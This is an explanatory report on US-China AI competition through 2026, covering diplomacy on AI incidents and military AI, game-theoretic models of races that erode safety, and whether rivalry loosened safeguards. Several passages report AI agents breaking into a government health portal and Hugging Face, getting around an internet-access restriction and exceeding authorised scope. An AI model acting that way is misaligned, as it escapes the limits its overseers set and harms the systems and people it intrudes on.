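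American companies soon accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

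The White House memo that followed in April also claimed that distillation is used to deliberately strip out a model's security protections, the Los Angeles Times reported. This would make the copies more dangerous than the originals, and the claim gives Washington a safety argument for protecting American companies. The chip controls may have encouraged the copying, because a company without enough chips for a long training run has more reason to copy the results of someone else's. But distillation takes so little computing power that companies with plenty of chips would be tempted too.

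In June 2026 foreigners briefly lost access to Anthropic's strongest models. The suspension applied to people from friendly countries as well as China, so it was at most partly aimed at Beijing.

### Steps in the other direction

The two governments also made concessions and held talks, so their rivalry was not a simple spiral of hostile moves. Biden and Xi first discussed the dangers of AI at length in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI. Talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation mainly wanted to discuss export controls. Biden and Xi still agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

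Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the leaders agreed to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons under human control. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement too broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system could still interpret warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might rely on it heavily. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and advised Trump's incoming team to continue the talks. About two weeks after the agreement, Washington tightened the chip controls again.

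In December 2025, Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. This went further than any earlier relaxation. Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was trying to build its own chips instead and was "probably many years behind". Chinese officials had already urged companies to avoid the H20 in the summer of 2025, after Washington banned it and then allowed it again, which suggests that customers who have been cut off may not come back when sales resume.

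The weak orders also suggest that China has put independence from American suppliers ahead of getting computing power now, perhaps because it expects a long contest. A government that was short of chips and racing to superintelligence would presumably buy every H200 it could. The evidence is limited, because Bessent has an interest in saying that the sales did little harm, and Chinese companies may have smuggled or rented other chips.

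### The talks of 2026

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel, and officials quietly explored new talks about it before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers still had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI. The summit produced boards on trade and investment and an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, but Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists no agreement on AI.

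Bessent then worked on the channel with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", in the White House's words (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

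Xi said the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead, perhaps a year and a half, CBS News reported. In January, Epoch AI had estimated the lead at seven months on average. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough might make cooperation harder just when the models had become more dangerous.

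In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times, but warned against illusions about their differences. The rule on rented chips appeared within a week and took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

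After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi saying only that AI should always remain under human control. Omitting weapons does not mean that China denies the agreement, but it leaves Beijing free to interpret it later. The Reuters, Bloomberg and VOA reports also mention no exchange of testing methods.

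Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "reasonable regulations", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. At the same summit in Shenzhen, he promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with the competition and that the United States "must stay ahead".

### What the governments left undefined

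| Subject | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | How far AI may advise, and how anyone would check |
| AI incidents, September 2026 | A communication channel | What counts as an incident, who answers and what happens next |
| AI risks and benefits, September 2026 | A regular dialogue | What the dialogue should produce |
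| Military AI, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major actions | What "major" and "involvement" mean, and any way to check |

Bessent described the military agreement inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a person. If a ship's computer shot down a swarm of drones faster than its crew could react, it would break the agreement as he first described it, but probably not as he described it afterwards. Centrum.cz points out that it is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation in advance. Neither government has explained how human control would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military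 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's advice unless there are clear limits on what it may decide. A person with three seconds to approve a strike is formally involved but may contribute very little. The Pentagon is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

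The incident channel has similar gaps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Possible triggers include a stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent and a financial market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, thinks a likely case is an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in the other country. VOA reported that an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government health data portal. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

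Triolo says that both governments would first have to require domestic AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident it does not know about. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and find technical staff to run the channel. As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would run it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

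Even a working channel may not settle the most important question in a crisis, which is whether an incident was deliberate. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would say it was an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Logs from the company that ran the agents would be better evidence than a denial, but they might also reveal how its models work. A warning sent before Beijing noticed the intrusion would be more convincing, since an attacker would have little reason to send one.

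These are small steps, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The 1963 nuclear hotline was just as modest, and a test ban followed within two months, but the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

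## How a race can lower safety: the formal models

Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of races to develop a dangerous technology. They use the models to work out when developers who fear a disaster would still cut safeguards to beat a rival. Each side in these models chooses its best move, expecting the other to do the same, whereas the sides in Richardson's equations don't plan ahead.

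### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
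- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity, which is how bad it is for a team if its rival wins. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out higher values, which would describe people who meant "Better dead than Red" literally.

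Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The most safety it can afford follows in four steps:

1. To overtake the leader, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful. Its safety level must be just below s − D.
2. If it does this, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − D. That is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
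4. The follower therefore holds back only if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

If D is the leader's lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams, the leader can choose a safety level of at most D/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. If D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 if it let the leader win, but almost 0.4 if it cut its own safety enough to overtake. If e is 1 and D is still 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. In both cases the leader wins and neither team makes a mistake, and the leader gives up safety only to stop the follower from overtaking it.

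In this model, a lead matters only relative to the points that precautions use up. Complete safety uses up one full point, so a D of 0.2 covers a fifth of it. If we read the points as time, a seven-month lead would be a D of 0.2 if complete safety took 35 extra months, but a D of 1 if it took seven. To judge how careful American developers can be without losing their lead, we therefore need to know how long the precautions take as well as how far behind China is.

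### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is high, so cutting corners gains little, but when µ is close to 0, cutting corners decides it and the teams take no precautions. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
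|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team then can't tell whether it needs to take risks. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so a disaster usually requires every team to be weak. If capabilities are public, the second team only has to be close behind the first. Public capabilities are therefore more dangerous than private ones in the second, fourth and fifth rows of the table, but less dangerous in the other two, where enmity and µ are both low.

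In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" argued that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build advanced AI. That is less true now that companies can test each other's released models. But what they keep private can still surprise their rivals, so the real situation is between the last two columns.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and "Racing to the Precipice" suggests encouraging groups to merge. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (a high µ), because a weak team is then less likely to win if there are more competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of them could have competed at the frontier.

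### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the tiniest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number, m, that they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

If m is 0, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model, including the D/e rule.

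More decisive races are more dangerous in nearly all the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine, because cutting corners is more likely to win them. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6. At lower values, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and those that learn they are close have less to gain from cutting corners. So the 2013 warning about openness applies mainly to races in which a small lead is nearly certain to win.

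They think decisiveness tends to rise as research nears its goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long a bomb would take, and they were spending far more to speed up the work. If AI follows the same pattern, Washington and Beijing would do better to share information about their capabilities early than late. But they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, and nobody knows how close AI is to whatever would count as the finish.

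Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gains less from its own caution if the other can cause a disaster anyway, and because the loser is usually the weaker and more reckless of the two. This version seems closer to the AI race, since a company that comes second still runs its models.

The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases, including the American build-up during the missile gap and South Africa, which kept its nuclear programme hidden and set off no race. These cases fit the idea that information affects how hard states compete. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build too many missiles without building them carelessly.

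### Safety research that raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. Two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. A disaster hurts both states and is always worse than losing the race.

In one model, a small improvement in safety can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it as soon as they can. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, they can both hold it back. Research that reduces the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead both states to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. Economists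 call this risk compensation.

The same thing can happen in the two-team race with D at 0.2 and e at 0.5. Suppose new research cuts the chance that a team with no precautions causes a disaster from 100 to 80 per cent. The follower now fears cutting corners less, so the leader has to lower its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2 to stay ahead. The total chance of disaster rises from 60 to 64 per cent. If the research instead halved the original danger, the total would fall to 40 per cent.

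This is a better reason to do more safety research, or to think about when to release it, than to give it up. Large safety improvements reduce the total risk, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be deploying their most dangerous systems. Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which governments might adopt after a partial improvement in safety even though serious dangers remain.

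Their other main result concerns the distance between the two states. Hatz summarises the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, but the danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed* depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the one behind is:

| | Laggard has little chance even if it cuts corners | Laggard has a fair chance if it cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity | Close race more dangerous | Close race usually more dangerous |
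| High enmity | Close race more dangerous | Wide gap more dangerous |

The paper compares the two states to runners. A runner who is somewhat behind and desperate to win has the strongest reason to take a short cut, because one who is far behind gives up and one who is level can hope to win fairly. If China were somewhat behind and desperate to win, pushing it slightly further back could make it take more risks, while pushing it much further back could make it give up. The paper cautions against using the model to decide which rival to hold back. It suggests that reducing enmity may be better, since higher enmity never makes the race safer in its model.

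### RAND's two games

The models so far assume a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, ask whether two countries would start one. Each chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The rest of the model has five parts:

- AGI is certain to arrive, and exactly one country develops it first.
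- That country gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B.
- If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first.
- If only one hurries, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.
- If either hurries, both pay a cost, c, when AGI arrives, even if the careful country gets there first.

With invented numbers of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, each country's expected payoff is as follows.

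| | Other country keeps the normal pace | Other country hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal pace | 60 | 36 − c |
| Hurry | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Hurrying raises a country's expected prize by 24, whatever the other country does. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Hurrying adds the loss c only if the other country keeps the normal pace, because if the other country hurries, both bear that loss anyway.

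If c is 10, hurrying gives a country a higher score in both columns. Both countries therefore hurry and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

If c is 40, a country that hurries while the other holds back gets 44, less than the 60 it would get if both held back. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. But mutual racing, at 20 each, is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would expect −4. RAND calls this a coordination game, with the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt. A country does better by holding back only if the chance that the other will do the same is more than 24/c, or 60 per cent here. A government that put the chance at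 50 per cent would hurry, even if it knew that both countries would be better off if neither did.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest over superintelligence is of the second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could also lead to war or loss of control. In RAND's terms, a large A comes with a large c. But restraint is stable only if the danger is large enough compared with the prize. If the gap between A and B doubled, c would have to be more than 48 instead of 24.

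Restraint can also survive a prisoner's dilemma if the game lasts many rounds. In RAND's model, the countries earn money from ordinary AI while AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. If one country hurries, the other punishes it by hurrying from then on. Suppose that in a round without AGI, each country earns 5 if both are careful and 4 if both hurry, and a country that hurries alone earns 6. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, both countries do better by staying careful. If the chance is 50 per cent, a country does better by breaking the agreement. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets closer. The threat of punishment also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up, which is difficult with AI.

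Several papers from 2026 model reasons to slow down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI*, which shares a co-author with that paper, Leonard Dung, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

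*Racing to Ruin* (2026) calculates what delay is worth. In one variant, a finished AI has a value of π/(r + λ), where π is the payoff per year, r is a discount rate and λ is the yearly risk of ruin, which depends on when the developer finishes. If r is 3 per cent and another year of work would reduce λ from 5 to 4 per cent, the extra year would make the finished AI worth about 14 per cent more. Leaving aside the lost year itself, waiting is then worthwhile unless finishing later reduces the payoff by more than an eighth, which is more likely when a rival is close.

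### Changing the assumptions

These models depend on a few strong assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately in the two-team race, with D at 0.2 and e at 0.5.

| Change | Leader's highest safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| Precautions slow a team half as much | 0.8 | 20% |
| Follower thinks the danger is a fifth smaller than it is | 0.2 | 80% |
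| Enmity is only 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| A third team is only 0.1 behind the leader | 0.2 | 80% |

The most important assumption in these models is that safety trades off against speed. Rendall and colleagues rely on it, and *Against racing to AGI* makes it a central assumption. If precautions didn't slow teams down, nobody would gain by dropping them, and the race to the bottom would disappear from all these models. In the example, the leader could choose complete safety if precautions slowed teams down only 40 per cent as much as in the original model. Some safety work probably pays for itself, since customers want AI agents that follow instructions. Waiting six months for outside tests is less likely to improve the product. The models therefore apply better to safeguards that delay a product without improving it.

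Most of the models also assume that both sides are equally worried about the danger. If the follower is less worried than the leader, it is more willing to skip precautions, and the leader has to take fewer to stay ahead. But even a completely reckless follower can't force the leader's safety level below D, because the follower has no precautions left to drop. A lead therefore protects safety to some extent, provided that the leader uses it to take precautions.

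In RAND's model, the less worried government determines the outcome. If one country believes that c is 40 and the other believes it is 10, the less worried country will hurry whatever its rival does. The rival, expecting this, does better by hurrying too. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a similar result by assuming that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. A democracy then takes less care against an autocracy than it would against another democracy. They base this assumption on research into military casualties, which may be a poor guide to how an autocratic government would feel about losing control of its own AI.

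Enmity falls if the winner does not take all. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity depends on the stakes as well as on hostility. Even bitter rivals would be unlikely to abandon safety for a slightly better fighter jet. If AI spreads as electricity did, coming second may do a country little harm, and the leader in the example can choose complete safety once e is no higher than D. Likewise, if B were 80 instead of 20 in RAND's game, hurrying would add only 6 to a country's expected prize, so a cost of 10 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. A promise to share the benefits of AGI could have the same effect, but only if the other country believed it.

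The last assumption is that states choose how careful to be. The RAND paper explicitly ignores the tactics of companies and assumes that governments guide them. A company may choose quite differently. Losing the race could bankrupt it, and a disaster could do little worse, since it could not pay for most of the damage. It might therefore act as if enmity were close to 1, even towards a competitor with which it is friendly. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite simplification, that the risk falls only on the developer who ignores safety.

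When companies are the ones racing, the leader's closest rival may be in its own country. Suppose the leader is an American company, the Chinese follower is 0.2 behind, and another American company is only 0.1 behind. The leader's safety level falls to 0.2 because of its American competitor, and an agreement with Beijing alone would not raise it. A law that held both American companies to a safety level of 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent without Chinese cooperation. If the law demanded more than 0.4, the Chinese company would gain by choosing a lower safety level than theirs, so further improvement would require a longer lead, less enmity or a deal with China.

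## Whether fear of the rival has loosened safeguards

The formal models predict that developers who fear a rival will give up safety to stay ahead. To show that this has happened between the United States and China, one would need evidence of three things:

1. Someone dropped a safeguard, weakened it or blocked a new one.
2. Fear of the foreign rival was a cause, so the decision would probably have been different without it.
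3. Competition among companies in the same country does not explain the decision as well.

The second is the hardest to establish, because a politician or executive who dislikes a rule for other reasons can still cite China against it. A stated reason is some evidence of a motive, but a decision that changed when the threat changed, or one that no other motive explains, would be better evidence.

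The table grades the main cases. "Strong" means there is direct evidence on all three points. "Weak" means that fear of the rival may have played a part, but another motive explains the decision about as well.

| Case | What happened to the safeguard | Rival named | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's AI order, 2025 | Companies' duty to report ended | Foreign rivals in general | Weak |
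| Pentagon speeds up military AI | More risk accepted for speed | None in the key passage | Strong |
| Campaign against state AI laws, 2025-26 | States kept passing them | China | Weak |
| Trump resists new federal rules, September 2026 | Voluntary accord instead | China | Weak |
| Google's pledge on weapons, 2025 | Dropped | Non-democracies, by implication | Weak |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Dropped | Competitors | Weak |
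| OpenAI's clause on competitors, 2025 | May be loosened in future | Any frontier developer | None |
| China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | Draft softened | None | Weak |
| China's resistance to global limits | No binding limits agreed | The United States, by implication | Weak |
| Safety practice at DeepSeek | Poor results in an American test | None | None |

### Washington

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. He did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). The White House said Biden's "onerous" requirements had threatened American technological leadership. In July 2025 it published the AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which promised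 to remove barriers and red tape.

Biden's order was a real safeguard, but Trump had reasons to revoke it that had little to do with China. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform's passage on AI did not mention China. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* notes that the Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks. Removing them would not help anyone build a better model than China's. The plan also kept some safety work, including government tests of frontier models for national security risks. Hostility to Biden's policies therefore explains the revocation at least as well as fear of China does.

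The strongest case is military. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into a variety of systems, he said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", Homeland Security Newswire reports. This is an explicit decision to accept AI that may not do what its users intend. Hegseth did not name a country in that passage, but armies prepare to fight foreign states, and competition for customers cannot explain his order. As with British battleships in 1909, the government is the customer and can act on its fear directly. The quotation is strong evidence of the motive but weak evidence of how much safety was lost, because it does not show which tests or approvals the Pentagon went on to skip.

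The campaign against state AI laws was less successful. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Advertisements for the ban used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1, so the argument about China did not persuade even the senators who used it most.

Trump tried again that November, writing that China could "easily catch" the United States unless Congress replaced the states' rules with a single federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). But in the same post he also complained that the states were endangering investment and promoting "woke AI". Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state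 AI laws in court and asked David Sacks to draft a federal law to replace them. A federal law could be at least as strict as the state laws, but challenging those laws before it exists leaves people with less protection in the meantime.

Companies would want a single set of rules even if China had no AI industry, because complying with one set is cheaper than complying with 50. They made similar arguments about China before frontier AI was an issue. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

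States have continued to pass AI safety laws despite the federal campaign against them. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York finalised a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The federal campaign may have weakened these laws or discouraged other states from passing their own.

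In September 2026 leaders of major AI companies asked for limits. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked for outside scrutiny, common safety standards among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian governments such as China's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

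Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, he said that people who wanted brakes were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

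This case meets the third condition unusually well. The heads of the leading American companies asked the government to restrain both their own companies and their domestic competitors, so competition between those companies can't explain why Trump said no.

It is weaker on the second condition, because Trump had several other reasons to refuse. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, point to his advisers and to the economy, which relied on about $1 trillion of investment in data centres that fiscal year. He listened to Jensen Huang, who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, and to Sacks, who dismissed the fears as "doomerism". Trump also called the danger a hoax, and someone who believes that would see little reason for safeguards even without a rival. He had also approved sales of advanced chips to China, which is odd if falling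 behind China was his main worry.

Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead is also a poor reason for refusing safeguards. In the formal models, a large lead lets a developer take precautions without being overtaken, but Trump treated precautions as a waste of that lead. He may have feared that even a brief slowdown would erase it, but he himself estimated the lead at at least a year.

Trump's position then softened without any obvious change in China. In early November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records his first sit-down interview after the election, with the columnist Ross Douthat, in which he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats. But he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald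 Trump says AI risks can be managed*. The election seems the more likely cause of the change. Fear of China may still limit how far he will go, and the evidence for that will be stronger if he later rejects a particular bill for that reason.

He had already accepted some safeguards. On 29 September, three days after his remark about brakes, he and leading technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that included independent audits, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). In November Amodei asked for such measures to be compulsory, with a ban on deploying the most advanced AI models if they fail safety requirements. Making them compulsory matters most when a race is close, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise as soon as a competitor catches up, and in models of such races that is when it is most tempted to do so.

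### What companies dropped and what they paused

In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes the company as saying at the time that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI, which comes close to naming China. But Google also risked losing military business to American competitors, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced partnerships with defence contractors in the previous few months.

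Anthropic's decision a year later mattered more for frontier AI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

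This is good evidence that competition loosened a safeguard, but much weaker evidence that fear of China did, because "a competitor" could as easily mean OpenAI as DeepSeek. Chinese models were about seven months behind, so the company most likely to overtake Anthropic during a pause was American. Amodei fears a Chinese lead, and that may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic would still have had to worry about OpenAI and Google even if China had agreed to stop.

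Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has included a clause that lets the company reduce its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause applies to developers in any country. Its existence does not show that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard or that the company wrote the clause with China in mind.

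A company can also use fear of China to ask for more safety work. In their proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about China and wanted the government to work with them on security. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. A government that fears what a rival might do with a dangerous model has a reason to find out what its own country's models can do and to prevent their theft.

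OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, which is the best evidence that companies can still slow down. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models when an agent got around a restriction on internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its models and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

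In each case, a company made a costly choice to be cautious while the president was insisting on speed. According to WYSO, Altman told *Fortune* that because of safety concerns, OpenAI would wait until at least 2027 to sell shares to the public.

But the pauses do not show that the pressure has gone. Two weeks is about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead, so OpenAI could stop for that long with little risk of China overtaking it, though an American competitor might be much closer. The companies were also responding to failures that had already happened, and Sacks noted that they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A safeguard that delays a model before anything has gone wrong would better test whether they are willing to give up a lead.

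Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if they were worried, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He is partly right, since the pauses show that a company can act alone. But as in RAND's coordination game, a company may hurry if it doubts that the others will hold back. Amodei was asking for a solution to that problem. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break antitrust law, so they may need the government's permission to make such an agreement.

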